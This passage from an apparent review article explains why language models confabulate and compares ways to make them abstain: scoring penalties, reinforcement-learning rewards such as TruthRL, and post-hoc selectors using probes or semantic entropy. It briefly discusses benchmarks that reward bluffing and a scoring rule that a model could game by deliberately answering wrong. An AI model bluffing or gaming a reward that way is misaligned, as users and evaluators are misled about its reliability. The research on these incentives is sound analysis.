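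The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users from 1 to 10. The grader is instructed to give 3 or 4 to a reply that does not meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a made-up answer. Several of the other tests also use language models as graders, and these sometimes accept long wrong answers, which further rewards bluffing.

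The count of nine out of ten slightly overstates the problem. IFEval includes tasks such as writing a summary of more than 300 words without commas, where "I don't know" is not a sensible reply. Humanity's Last Exam ranks models mainly by accuracy, but it also reports calibration error, which was above 70% for most models at the time. Still, most of the ten use questions that a model may be unable to answer.

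Two months later, Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of the kind Kalai and colleagues wanted. It asks factual questions from industries and academic fields in which people use language models, and its main index scores wrong guesses below abstentions. But Kalai and colleagues had argued that new tests would do little while hundreds of old ones still rewarded guessing. They repeated this argument in *Nature* in 2026, so they evidently did not think the old tests had changed enough.

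### How sure a model should be before it answers

A scorer can make abstaining worthwhile by taking points off for errors. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −*L*. If *p* is the chance that the model's best answer is right, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. This is above 0 when

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*). Solving for *L* gives the penalty that produces a chosen threshold: *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

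| Threshold *t* | Penalty *L* | Average score for an answer with a 60% chance | Average score for an answer with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

In the 2025 version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues give a penalty of 2 for a confidence threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3. A test that used a penalty of 2 would have a true threshold of about 67%, so a model that was 70% sure would score higher on average by answering, even if it was told to answer only above 75%.

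For some questions, even a tiny penalty for wrong answers is enough to make abstaining the better choice. A model that has no information about Kalai's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, so it scores better on average by abstaining if a wrong answer loses more than 1/364 of a point.

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out this rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition machines, such as those that read printed characters. These machines can reject an unclear character and pass it to a person. Chow showed that the machine should do so whenever the probability of its best guess falls below a fixed threshold, which depends only on the values assigned to an error, a rejection and a correct reading. No other rule makes fewer errors for the same share of rejections. Chow assumed that the machine's probabilities are correct, which is a much bigger assumption for a language model.

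Exams with negative marking apply the same rule to people. If a right answer earns *a*, a blank *b* and a wrong answer *w*, the threshold is (*b* − *w*)/(*a* − *w*). Kalai and colleagues mention several such exams, and the table gives the thresholds for four of them. NEET is an Indian entrance exam for medical schools, GATE is an Indian entrance exam for postgraduate engineering, and the AMC 12 is an American mathematics contest.

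| Exam | Right, blank, wrong | Options | Threshold | Chance of a blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, until 2016 | 1, 0, −1/4 | 5 | 20% | 20% |
| GATE, one-mark questions | 1, 0, −1/3 | 4 | 25% | 25% |
| NEET | 4, 0, −1 | 4 | 20% | 25% |
| AMC 12 | 6, 1.5, 0 | 5 | 25% | 20% |

These penalties do little more than offset the expected gain from blind guessing. A student who could rule out one option on the old SAT gained on average by guessing among the rest, and a blind guess on NEET earns a quarter of a mark on average. The lowest confidence threshold above zero that Kalai and colleagues suggest for language models is 50%, so they ask for much more caution than examiners usually do.

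### Stating the threshold in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a sentence to each question in the established benchmarks. The sentence would list the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know", and instruct the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident.

Earlier tests for confabulation often penalized errors without telling the model. A developer then has to guess how cautious the model should be, and a model suited to a small penalty will do badly on a test with a large one. If the question states how confident the model must be to answer, one model can be the best at every confidence threshold by answering when its chance of being right meets the threshold and abstaining otherwise. Kalai and colleagues call this "behavioral calibration". Testers can check for it by asking the same questions with different thresholds and comparing the rates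 of right and wrong answers, without asking the model for a probability.

The same idea can also help without any training. Kalai and colleagues credit a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues with "risk-informing" prompts, which state the penalties. The I-CALM method also states the payoffs in the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. A user can then ask the same model for its best guess at an acronym but require near certainty about an elevator's capacity.

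Stating the payoffs is often not enough. Kalai and colleagues warned four leading models about large penalties, and all four still ended with negative scores. Developers have therefore tried putting the payoffs into training, where a model that ignores them loses reward.

### One point, nothing, or minus one

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used the simplest reward that treats errors and abstentions differently: +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Under the formula above, a model maximizes this reward by answering when it is more than 50% likely to be right.

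They trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers each question several times. Training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average for the group and less likely if it is below. The size of the push, called the advantage, is

*A* = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose a model responds to a question twice, abstaining once and giving a wrong answer once. If both responses receive a reward of −1, both rewards equal the group mean, so training favors neither response. TruthRL gives the abstention 0 and the wrong answer −1. The mean is then −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer has an advantage of −1.

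In a larger group, whether training encourages or discourages abstention depends on how many of the other answers are right. If a model answers eight times, with two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, the mean reward is −0.25 and the abstentions are above it. If four are right and two wrong, the mean is +0.25 and the abstentions are below it. Wei and colleagues say that any group with at least one right answer discourages abstention, but under the formula this happens only when right answers outnumber wrong ones. Right answers still always get the largest push.

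Wei and colleagues compared this reward with a binary one, which gave +1 for right answers and −1 for everything else. GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so this is equivalent to the 1 and 0 of an ordinary test. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of factual questions, including CRAG and Natural Questions. They also ran a version of R-Tuning in which the models learned to say "I don't know" to questions they had got wrong in all 256 attempts. The table gives averages over the four sets when the models had no documents to consult.

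| Training | Llama: right, wrong, abstained | Qwen: right, wrong, abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 32.1%, 53.1%, 14.8% | 22.7%, 61.4%, 15.9% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9%, 33.5%, 46.6% | 9.8%, 11.3%, 78.9% |
| Binary reward | 36.7%, 63.3%, 0% | 28.6%, 70.6%, 0.8% |
| TruthRL | 31.0%, 20.5%, 48.5% | 18.6%, 12.9%, 68.5% |

As Kalai and colleagues would predict, the binary reward made both models almost stop abstaining, and both got more questions right and more questions wrong. TruthRL cut Llama's wrong answers by more than half while lowering its right answers by about one percentage point. R-Tuning reduced Llama's right and wrong answers by about the same proportion, so abstaining did little to make the remaining answers more reliable.

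The results were better still when the models could consult documents. On CRAG, TruthRL cut the share of questions Llama answered wrong from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised the share it answered right from 48.8% to 56.6%. The binary reward raised the share of right answers further, to 60.3%, but Llama still answered 39.5% of questions wrong.

Wei and colleagues judged the methods by a "truthfulness" score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. TruthRL's training reward uses the same scoring, so TruthRL was likely to do well. But the result does not depend much on this choice. In the tests without documents, Llama scores higher with TruthRL than with the binary reward whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 13% of the credit for a right one. For Qwen, the threshold is 17%.

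### Raising and lowering the reward for abstaining

A developer can reward abstention directly instead of changing the penalty for errors. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention *r*, a model with probability *p* of being right does better on average by answering when 2*p* − 1 > *r*, or *p* > (1 + *r*)/2.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tried different values of *r* on two small models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B. The questions came from MedMCQA, a dataset of Indian medical entrance exam questions, with "I don't know" added as a fifth option. They trained the models on about 8,000 questions and tested them on about 100. The thresholds in the table follow from the formula.

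| Reward *r* | Threshold | Granite: right, wrong, abstained | Qwen: right, wrong, abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 44.8%, 48.6%, 6.6% | 65.4%, 27.3%, 7.3% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1%, 50.8%, 0% | 60.6%, 39.3%, 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4%, 46.4%, 7% | 60.0%, 33.3%, 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15%, 6%, 78% | 55.7%, 27%, 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0%, 0%, 100% | 48%, 10.3%, 41% |

The reward clearly controls how often the models abstain. Jha and colleagues conclude that values between about −0.25 and 0.3 consistently reduce wrong answers without severely reducing accuracy, but their figures don't support this. At 0, the number of questions Granite answered correctly fell by two-thirds, and at 0.3 it stopped answering altogether.

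Qwen's results are better, but only at the highest reward, *r* = 0.3, where its answers and abstentions earned an average of 0.50 points, compared with 0.40 for the untrained model under the same scoring. With *r* = 0, the trained model earned 0.29 points and the untrained one 0.38, so the training seems to have made it worse at what it was rewarded for. With about 100 test questions, a difference of that size could be chance.

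Jha and colleagues also trained Granite on open-ended mathematics problems. With *r* = −0.25, its share of right answers rose to 66%, but it never abstained. Before training, it had abstained only 0.03% of the time, so there were almost no abstentions for the reward to reinforce.

With a fixed *r*, the developer has to choose the same threshold for all questions. A method by Jiayun Wu and colleagues (2026) lets the user state a threshold *t* and sets the reward for abstaining to 2*t* − 1. The formula then gives a threshold of exactly *t*, so the method is the training equivalent of writing the threshold into a test question.

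Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe that method in *TIAR* but object that the user has to set the risk. They want the reward to adapt to each question automatically. They also object to TruthRL's fixed 50% threshold because they think it treats all questions as equally difficult.

TIAR starts from the same GRPO groups. For each question, Pan and colleagues estimate the model's chance of success, *p̂*, as the share of right answers among the attempts that did not abstain. By abstaining, the model avoids an expected loss of 1 − *p̂* but gives up an expected gain of *p̂*, so they set the ideal reward for abstaining at the difference, 1 − 2*p̂*. This is +1 if every answer was wrong, 0 if half were right and −1 if all were right.

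Using this number directly as the reward for abstaining raises the group's mean reward on hard questions, which shrinks the advantage of the rare right answers that training should strengthen most. When Pan and colleagues tried this, accuracy was 0.76 percentage points lower than with TruthRL. TIAR therefore calculates the advantages from TruthRL's rewards first, then adds 1 − 2*p̂* to the advantage of abstentions only.

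For a group of eight attempts with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, TruthRL gives the right answer an advantage of about 2.1 and each abstention about 0.7. The estimate *p̂* is 1/6, so TIAR adds 0.67 to each abstention's advantage, raising it to about 1.4. The right answer's advantage doesn't change.

TIAR strengthens the incentive without changing the threshold. Both TruthRL's advantage for abstaining and TIAR's addition change from positive to negative when *p̂* reaches one-half, so the model should still answer above 50% and abstain below it. A fixed threshold doesn't assume that all questions are equally hard, because the threshold reflects how bad an error is and *p* already accounts for the question's difficulty.

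The results fit this reading. Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 656 questions from CRAG and tested them on AbstentionBench, which includes many questions with no good answer. They measured abstention by the F1 score, which is high only if a model abstains on most of the questions it should and few of the others. For Llama, TIAR beat TruthRL on only 17 of the 31 datasets, with almost the same average accuracy (72.6% against 72.7%). Each result comes from a single training run. An intermediate version that added only 0.3 times the correction did worse than either, which suggests that results vary a lot between runs.

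### A reward for saying what is missing

A bare "I don't know" doesn't much help someone who has left a number out of a math problem. Liang and colleagues trained a model, Abstain-R1, to explain why it declines to answer. Its reward depends on whether the question has an answer, which the researchers know in advance.

| Reply | Question with an answer | Question without one |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
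| Wrong or invented answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" with a correct explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" without one | −1 | 0.3 |

The model can earn another point for using the required format. During training, a small language model compares each explanation with a reference to check whether the explanation identifies what is missing. Liang and colleagues chose a strict checker to make it harder for their model to earn the extra 0.7 with a vague explanation.

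This reward encourages quite different behavior from TruthRL's. A model that is certain a question has an answer, but has no idea what it is, should guess, because a wrong answer carries no penalty and "I don't know" loses a point. It should abstain only when it thinks the question is probably faulty. If it has an even chance of answering a sound question correctly and can always explain the fault in a bad one, it should abstain when the chance of a fault is above 60%. If its explanations are always wrong, the threshold rises to about 83%.

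Fine-tuning followed by training with this reward made Liang and colleagues' model much better at spotting faulty questions. But the reward would not stop the model from making up a date when asked for Kalai's birthday, because that question has a real answer.

### Paying for honest confidence

A model can also state how sure it is and leave the decision to the reader. Mehul Damani and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology train models to do this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). After reasoning about a question, the model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical overview, writes out the reward as

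*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since the 1950s. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong answer with no confidence earns 0.

The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best score on average by stating her real belief. The proof is short. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is

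*p* − [*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²] = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence, and it is zero when *q* = *p*. A model with a 60% chance of being right therefore scores 0.36 on average if it states 60% confidence, but only 0.20 if it states 100%. The maximum average score, *p*², also rises with *p*, so the model still scores best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

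Other proper rules can fail on that last point. The logarithmic score subtracts −ln *q* for a right answer and −ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. An honest model with a 50% chance of being right would then average 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19. It could get 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which would beat honesty whenever its real chance of being right was below about 65%. The *Guide* attributes the Brier score's immunity to its upper limit of 1, but the weight of the penalty also matters. Doubling that weight would make the expected reward for honesty *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is below 50%, so deliberate errors would again score higher.

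This reward is closely related to the thresholds that Kalai and colleagues propose. Suppose a tester asks a question at every threshold *t* from 0 to 1, adding 1 − *t* points for a right answer and subtracting *t* for a wrong one. A model that answers whenever its confidence *q* is above *t* scores a total of *q* − *q*²/2 if it is right and −*q*²/2 if it is wrong. These totals are exactly half of Damani and colleagues' rewards, so training on the Brier score is like preparing a model for all the thresholds at once.

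Damani and colleagues report that their method greatly improved calibration on various datasets and kept accuracy high, including on kinds of questions not used in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. Their method also did better than separate classifiers trained to judge the answers afterwards.

### Who sets the penalty

Each of these rewards depends on a judgment about how bad an error is. Kalai and colleagues say the ideal penalty would match the real-world harm an error does, but that this is impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They propose stating the threshold openly, even if it is arbitrary or random. Similarly, an exam penalty is fair to students if it is stated in the instructions, even if they dislike it.

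This is a good answer for tests, which only need to compare models by the same rule. It is less convincing for a product, because few people who ask a chatbot about a medicine will add that they want an answer only if it is at least 95% certain. The developer therefore has to choose a default. TruthRL and TIAR both reward an answer with a 55% chance of being right, which is reasonable in a pub quiz but would be reckless when someone asks about a drug dose. Having the model state its confidence avoids building one penalty into it, but readers then have to know how to act on an answer marked "70%".

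Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" hides differences between errors. A birthday wrong by one day gets the same score as one wrong by six months.

### Lower scores on the leaderboard

Penalizing errors in training may make a company's model look worse. In Wei and colleagues' tests without documents, training with TruthRL instead of the binary reward lowered the share of correct answers by 6 percentage points for Llama and 10 for Qwen. The TruthRL models made far fewer mistakes, but they would rank lower on an ordinary leaderboard.

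Kalai and colleagues think a few special tests of confabulation won't solve the problem, because abstaining lowers a model's scores on nearly every test that counts only right answers. By contrast, they say, a developer can use a single test to stop a model from beginning replies with "Certainly", because dropping the word doesn't lower its scores on anything else.

Some developers evidently accept a small loss in accuracy. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini although it got slightly fewer SimpleQA questions right than the older o4-mini, and it published both models' error rates alongside their accuracy. But the loss was small and on one test, so it is little evidence of whether a company would give up 10 points on a benchmark that its customers watch.

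Stating a confidence threshold for answering would, in principle, make the sacrifice unnecessary. Kalai and colleagues point out that an ordinary test has a threshold of 0, and suggest telling the model to make its best guess "as if you were taking an exam". A model that followed such instructions could answer every question on an accuracy leaderboard and still abstain where errors matter more. But to learn this it would need training with many different penalties for wrong answers, and TruthRL's models were trained with only one.

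## The case for deciding outside the model whether to answer

A model trained with one fixed penalty for errors has one level of caution, and a developer who wants a different level has to train it again. Selective answering moves the decision to abstain out of the model. The model answers every question as well as it can, and separate software gives each answer a confidence score. If the score is below a threshold, the user sees "I don't know" instead of the answer. Chow's character-reading machines rejected unclear letters in the same way. By changing the threshold, a developer can use the same model for a pub quiz and for questions about drug doses.

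On this view, developers should train the model only to answer well, which they do anyway, and use the score to decide which answers to withhold. This works only if the score separates right answers from wrong ones well.

### Four ways to score an answer

Researchers often judge a confidence score by its AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. Only the ranking matters, so a score that is far too high for every answer can still have an AUROC of 1.

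The score that takes the least compute is the probability the model gave to the words of its answer, averaged so that long answers aren't penalized. This score reflects uncertainty about wording as well as facts, since a model that always names Paris as the capital of France may still split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris". It also depends on the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open models and measured each answer's probability after different prompts. The average AUROC was 0.568, barely better than chance, when an answer followed the bare question, and 0.757 when the same answer followed the prompt that had produced it.

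A developer can also ask the model whether its answer is right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Anthropic, 2022) introduced a method for this called P(True), in which the model receives the question and its proposed answer and labels the answer "True" or "False". The score is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False".

Alternatively, the model can state its confidence as a number. These numbers are often wrong, but a developer who has some answers already marked right or wrong can correct them. If a model is right only 70% of the time when it states 90%, the software can treat 90% as 70%. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), this kind of correction reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16–27 percentage points to about 3 or less in four models. The correction can't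 help a model that is equally sure of its right and wrong answers, because it doesn't improve the ranking of answers by confidence.

A third kind of score measures whether the model gives the same answer repeatedly. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) draw ten answers to each question and use a language model to group those that mean the same thing, judged by whether each implies the other. They then calculate the entropy of the groups, much as R-Tuning-U does for its ten attempts. Llama 2 always said Portugal when asked which country has fado as its national music, so the semantic entropy was zero. When asked what a protein called STARD10 does, it gave a different function each time.

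Averaged over 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. But it requires ten extra answers per question, and its grouping of answers by meaning can be too strict, as when it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers. It also misses mistakes that the model repeats consistently across its answers.

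The fourth score comes from a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). A simple probe calculates *p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*), where **h** is the list of activations at the end of the answer and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The developer fits **w** and *b* to answers already marked right or wrong. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) reports that such probes can predict a model's errors. Once fitted, a probe adds almost no computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) proposes fitting a probe to predict semantic entropy instead, which requires no marked answers and avoids generating ten samples for each new question.

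Farquhar and colleagues' probe had an average AUROC of 0.687, worse than semantic entropy, but they trained it on only 400 questions from each set, while later researchers used thousands.

### Better answers or better abstentions

A selector can answer any share of the questions, depending on its threshold, but a model trained to abstain usually has a fixed coverage. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the R-Tuning team) compared the two fairly by setting the selector's threshold so that it answered as many questions as the trained model. At the same coverage, the method with the lower risk is better.

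They then split the risk into two parts. Suppose the original model answers all *N* questions and gets a share *r*₀ of them wrong, making *r*₀*N* errors. An abstention method with coverage *c* answers *cN* questions and can remove errors in two ways:

- It can change the answers. Let *A* be the number of answers it corrects minus the number it spoils, divided by *cN*. This is its answering ability, and it removes *A* · *cN* errors.
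- It can withhold wrong answers. Let *D* be the share of its abstentions that fall on questions the original model got wrong. This is its distinguishing ability, and it removes *D* · (1 − *c*)*N* errors.

Subtracting both from *r*₀*N* and dividing by the *cN* answers that remain gives the risk:

*r* = *r*₀/*c* − *A* − *D*(1 − *c*)/*c*.

In an invented example, a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. A selector withholds 30 answers, 24 of them wrong, which leaves 16 errors in 70 answers, a risk of 22.9%. A model trained to abstain also declines 30 questions, 24 of which the original model got wrong. On the other 70, it corrects five more answers than it spoils, so it makes 11 errors, a risk of 15.7%. Both have a distinguishing ability of 80%, so the trained model's lower risk comes entirely from better answers.

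TruthRL's results resembled those of the trained model in this example. After TruthRL, Qwen2.5-7B answered 72.7% of TriviaQA questions, with a risk of 16.2%. At the same coverage, a selector that used semantic entropy to decide which of the original model's answers to give had a risk of 22.1%. But 86.8% of the selector's abstentions were on questions the original model got wrong, compared with 86.2% of TruthRL's. TruthRL had the lower risk because its answering ability was 6.1 percentage points, while a selector's is zero.

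The result was similar across three models and three sets of questions. Distinguishing ability averaged 84.3% for TruthRL and 84.6% for semantic entropy, but only 74.8% for P(True) and 59.5% for token probability. TruthRL's answering ability averaged 5.1 points. On TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-7B, token probability reached only 43.8%, compared with about 40% for abstaining at random. The models reasoned before answering, so their reasoning had probably determined the answer, right or wrong, before they wrote it out.

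The formula is exact, but the names of its parts can mislead. Suppose training corrects ten wrong answers and makes ten right ones wrong, and the model then abstains on the ten questions it would now get wrong. It gives no more correct answers than before, yet the ten corrections count toward its answering ability in the formula. The ten abstentions count against its distinguishing ability, because the original model answered those questions correctly. The split therefore can't prove that TruthRL makes a model no better than a selector at deciding when to answer. A more direct test is to train a model only to answer better, add a selector, and see whether the combination does as well as TruthRL.

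### Training for accuracy, then selecting

Zhang and colleagues call this combination TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". They first train the model by reinforcement learning with the binary reward (+1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else). Kalai and colleagues blame this kind of scoring for confabulation, but in TAPS a bad guess does no harm if the selector withholds it.

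Zhang and colleagues tested TAPS on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering. The questions came from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, and the models could not look anything up. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same data with R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO, another reinforcement learning method that adjusts the credit for abstaining during training. The table gives the average risk over the nine combinations of model and question set. Each row gives risk at the trained method's coverage.

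| Method trained to abstain | Average coverage | Its risk | Original model, semantic entropy | TAPS, semantic entropy | TAPS, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 42.7% | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward 0 | 55.8% | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 41.4% | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

The three trained methods can't be ranked against each other from this table, because they answered different shares of the questions.

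R-Tuning, the method in the comparison that changes the training data, did worse than filtering the original model's answers. This may be partly because R-Tuning trains the model on correct answers it did not know. Zhang and colleagues also counted every "I am unsure" as an abstention, although a developer could instead set a threshold on the probability of that phrase. They did not test Idk-SFT or training on invented people, so the result is evidence against only one way of adding examples of ignorance.

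TruthRL, which changes the training objective, clearly beat a selector applied to the original model, but that advantage disappeared when the selector used an equally well-trained model. Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with three different abstention rewards, which gave 27 comparisons. TAPS with a probe had lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of them, and its risk was 1.5 percentage points lower on average.

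That average combines very different results. On Qwen3-8B, TAPS with a probe beat TruthRL by 5.1 points, but on the other two models it was 0.3 points worse, which is better described as a tie. Even a tie counts against the view that a model must learn when to abstain, because TAPS had no training in abstention. TruthRL still has a practical advantage, since the model abstains without extra software.

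TAPS also makes it much easier to control how often a model answers. According to the formula for abstention rewards, TruthRL's rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 should produce confidence thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. A model that followed these thresholds would answer far fewer questions at the highest reward than at the lowest. But Qwen2.5-7B answered 73.9%, 72.7% and 72.7% of TriviaQA questions, and coverage varied by less than five percentage points in eight of the nine combinations. Jha and colleagues' models had responded strongly to similar changes, so the details of training may matter a great deal.

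Accuracy training often made token probability, P(True) and semantic entropy worse at separating Llama-3.1-8B's right answers from its wrong ones. The probe was affected less because Zhang and colleagues fitted a new one after training.

A developer can also combine the two approaches. Zhang and colleagues added a probe to the TruthRL version of Qwen3-8B, and at low coverage the combination sometimes beat TAPS on Natural Questions and PopQA. But a selector can only withhold more of TruthRL's answers, not recover ones the model never gave.

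### Thresholds and questions that were not in training

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* compares reinforcement learning with selection on a somewhat larger model, Qwen3-14B. For a stated threshold *t*, a right answer earns 1 − *t* points, a wrong one loses *t*, and an abstention earns nothing. The researchers trained four versions of the model with rewards at thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, then tested them at 65% and 85%.

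They also built two selectors for the original model's answers. One is a simple filter based on P(True). It estimates the chance that an answer is right as σ(α*z* + β), where *z* is the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False", and α and β are fitted to 500 marked TriviaQA answers. The other is a learned selector, a copy of Qwen3-14B fine-tuned to judge 8,000 of the model's answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions and then calibrated on the same 500 marked answers. The table averages results at the two test thresholds.

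| System | TriviaQA: coverage, risk, points per question | NQ-Open: coverage, risk, points per question |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4%, 42.9%, −0.141 | 57.1%, 74.1%, −0.279 |
| Best version trained with rewards | 27.6%, 22.1%, +0.009 | 10.0%, 48.5%, −0.023 |
| P(True) filter | 20.2%, 23.0%, +0.024 | 10.7%, 63.6%, −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9%, 14.5%, +0.042 | 9.5%, 43.0%, −0.012 |
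| Always abstain | 0%, –, 0 | 0%, –, 0 |

On TriviaQA, the learned selector answered more questions than the filter and got fewer of them wrong. The average overstates the gain in coverage, because at the 85% threshold the filter released only two answers out of 2,000. But the selector was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, since at the 65% threshold both answered about 40% of the questions and the selector's risk was 16.2%, compared with 23.0% for the filter.

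The experiments with rewards were inconclusive. The researchers varied how many attempts they compared at a time, how many thresholds the model practiced with, and whether the penalty changed with the threshold. None of these changes helped in all three training runs. When the threshold rose from 65% to 85%, the best version's coverage fell by only about two points, while the learned selector's coverage fell from about 41% to 21%.

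A likely reason is the reward itself. If every attempt at a question gives an answer, a higher threshold lowers every reward by the same amount, which cancels out when each attempt is compared with the others. Some attempts must abstain for the model to get a signal about the downside of guessing.

The comparison was uneven, since the selector learned from 2,000 questions and the models trained with rewards learned from 504. But the selectors also took less time to train. Training three of them took 1.9 hours, while the twelve runs with rewards took 23.7 hours.

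Selection did much worse on NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions. The researchers used the selector without refitting it, and it scored below a system that always abstains. At a threshold of 65%, it needed an error rate of at most 35% on the questions it answered to break even, but its error rate was 45.7%. At 85%, it needed at most 15%, and its error rate was 33.8%.

Some of those errors were probably right answers in a different form, because the grading required an exact match with a listed answer. A reviewer checked 150 responses from both tests and found that 40 the program had marked as errors were correct. Correcting those grades barely changed the result on TriviaQA and raised the selector's score on NQ-Open only to −0.004.

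### What the score has to learn from

A selector needs answers marked right or wrong, even if the model does not. Without them, a developer can rank answers by semantic entropy but can't tell what error rate a threshold will produce. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a way to choose the threshold. Suppose 200 marked answers pass a threshold and ten of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 5%, but with so few answers the true rate could plausibly be 8%. The method uses this upper figure and picks the threshold that releases the most answers while keeping the figure below the developer's limit.

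Such a guarantee holds only for questions like the marked ones, and the failure on NQ-Open shows how easily that condition can fail. Probes have the same weakness. *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (2025) found that probes fitted to one set of multiple-choice questions did poorly on others. Zhang and colleagues fitted a separate probe for every model and question set, so their results show what probes can do under favorable conditions. But TAPS did only slightly worse with semantic entropy instead of a probe. At TruthRL's coverage, its average risk rose by 1.4 points, to 27.4%.

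Some errors are hard to detect however many marked answers the developer has. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. He was born in Honolulu, but his name and Chicago often occur together in the corpus, so the model produces the wrong answer much as it would recall a fact. For Llama-3-8B, detection methods had AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93 on errors without such an association, but only 0.48 to 0.69 on errors with one. Errors with such an association made up 16% of the model's errors overall and about 29% for the most popular subjects.

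The same problem appeared outside selection when Cheang and colleagues trained a model to refuse questions. The model learned to refuse 82% of the easier kind and 33% of the harder kind.

The models in the two main comparisons also have only 7 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the best models. The evidence on how well selection works for larger models is mixed. Farquhar and colleagues found that P(True) seemed to improve with model size. But when Kalai and colleagues tried the two-answer check on four leading models, all four lost some right answers.

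Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, had similar trouble with Llama-3.3-70B on SimpleQA. Without a selector, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Their probe stopped the answer and replaced it with an abstention whenever a word looked too doubtful. They had to give up about half of the right answers to reduce errors meaningfully, which they considered impractical.

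### Answers that are partly right

Withholding a whole answer makes sense when the answer is a name or a date. But if a biography contains forty claims and three are wrong, replacing it with "I don't know" would also discard the thirty-seven correct ones.

A probe can instead mark the doubtful parts of an answer. Obeso and colleagues had Claude check the names, dates and citations in long answers against the web, then trained probes to predict its labels. For Llama-3.3-70B, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy. At a threshold where it wrongly flagged 10% of the correct details, it caught about 70% of the invented ones.

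The marking was expensive, and Claude agreed with a human checker in only 84% of 50 cases. Short questions are cheaper to mark, but probes fitted only to those had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long answers. Verdicts on one model's answers also worked for fitting another model's probe, so developers can share the cost.

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) describes a method that makes doubtful claims vaguer instead of deleting them. The model splits its answer into separate claims and states its confidence in each. For every doubtful claim, it writes a series of less specific versions, such as "born in July 1897" and then "born in 1897" for "born on July 24, 1897". The software keeps the most specific version that clears the confidence threshold, and the model puts the claims back together.

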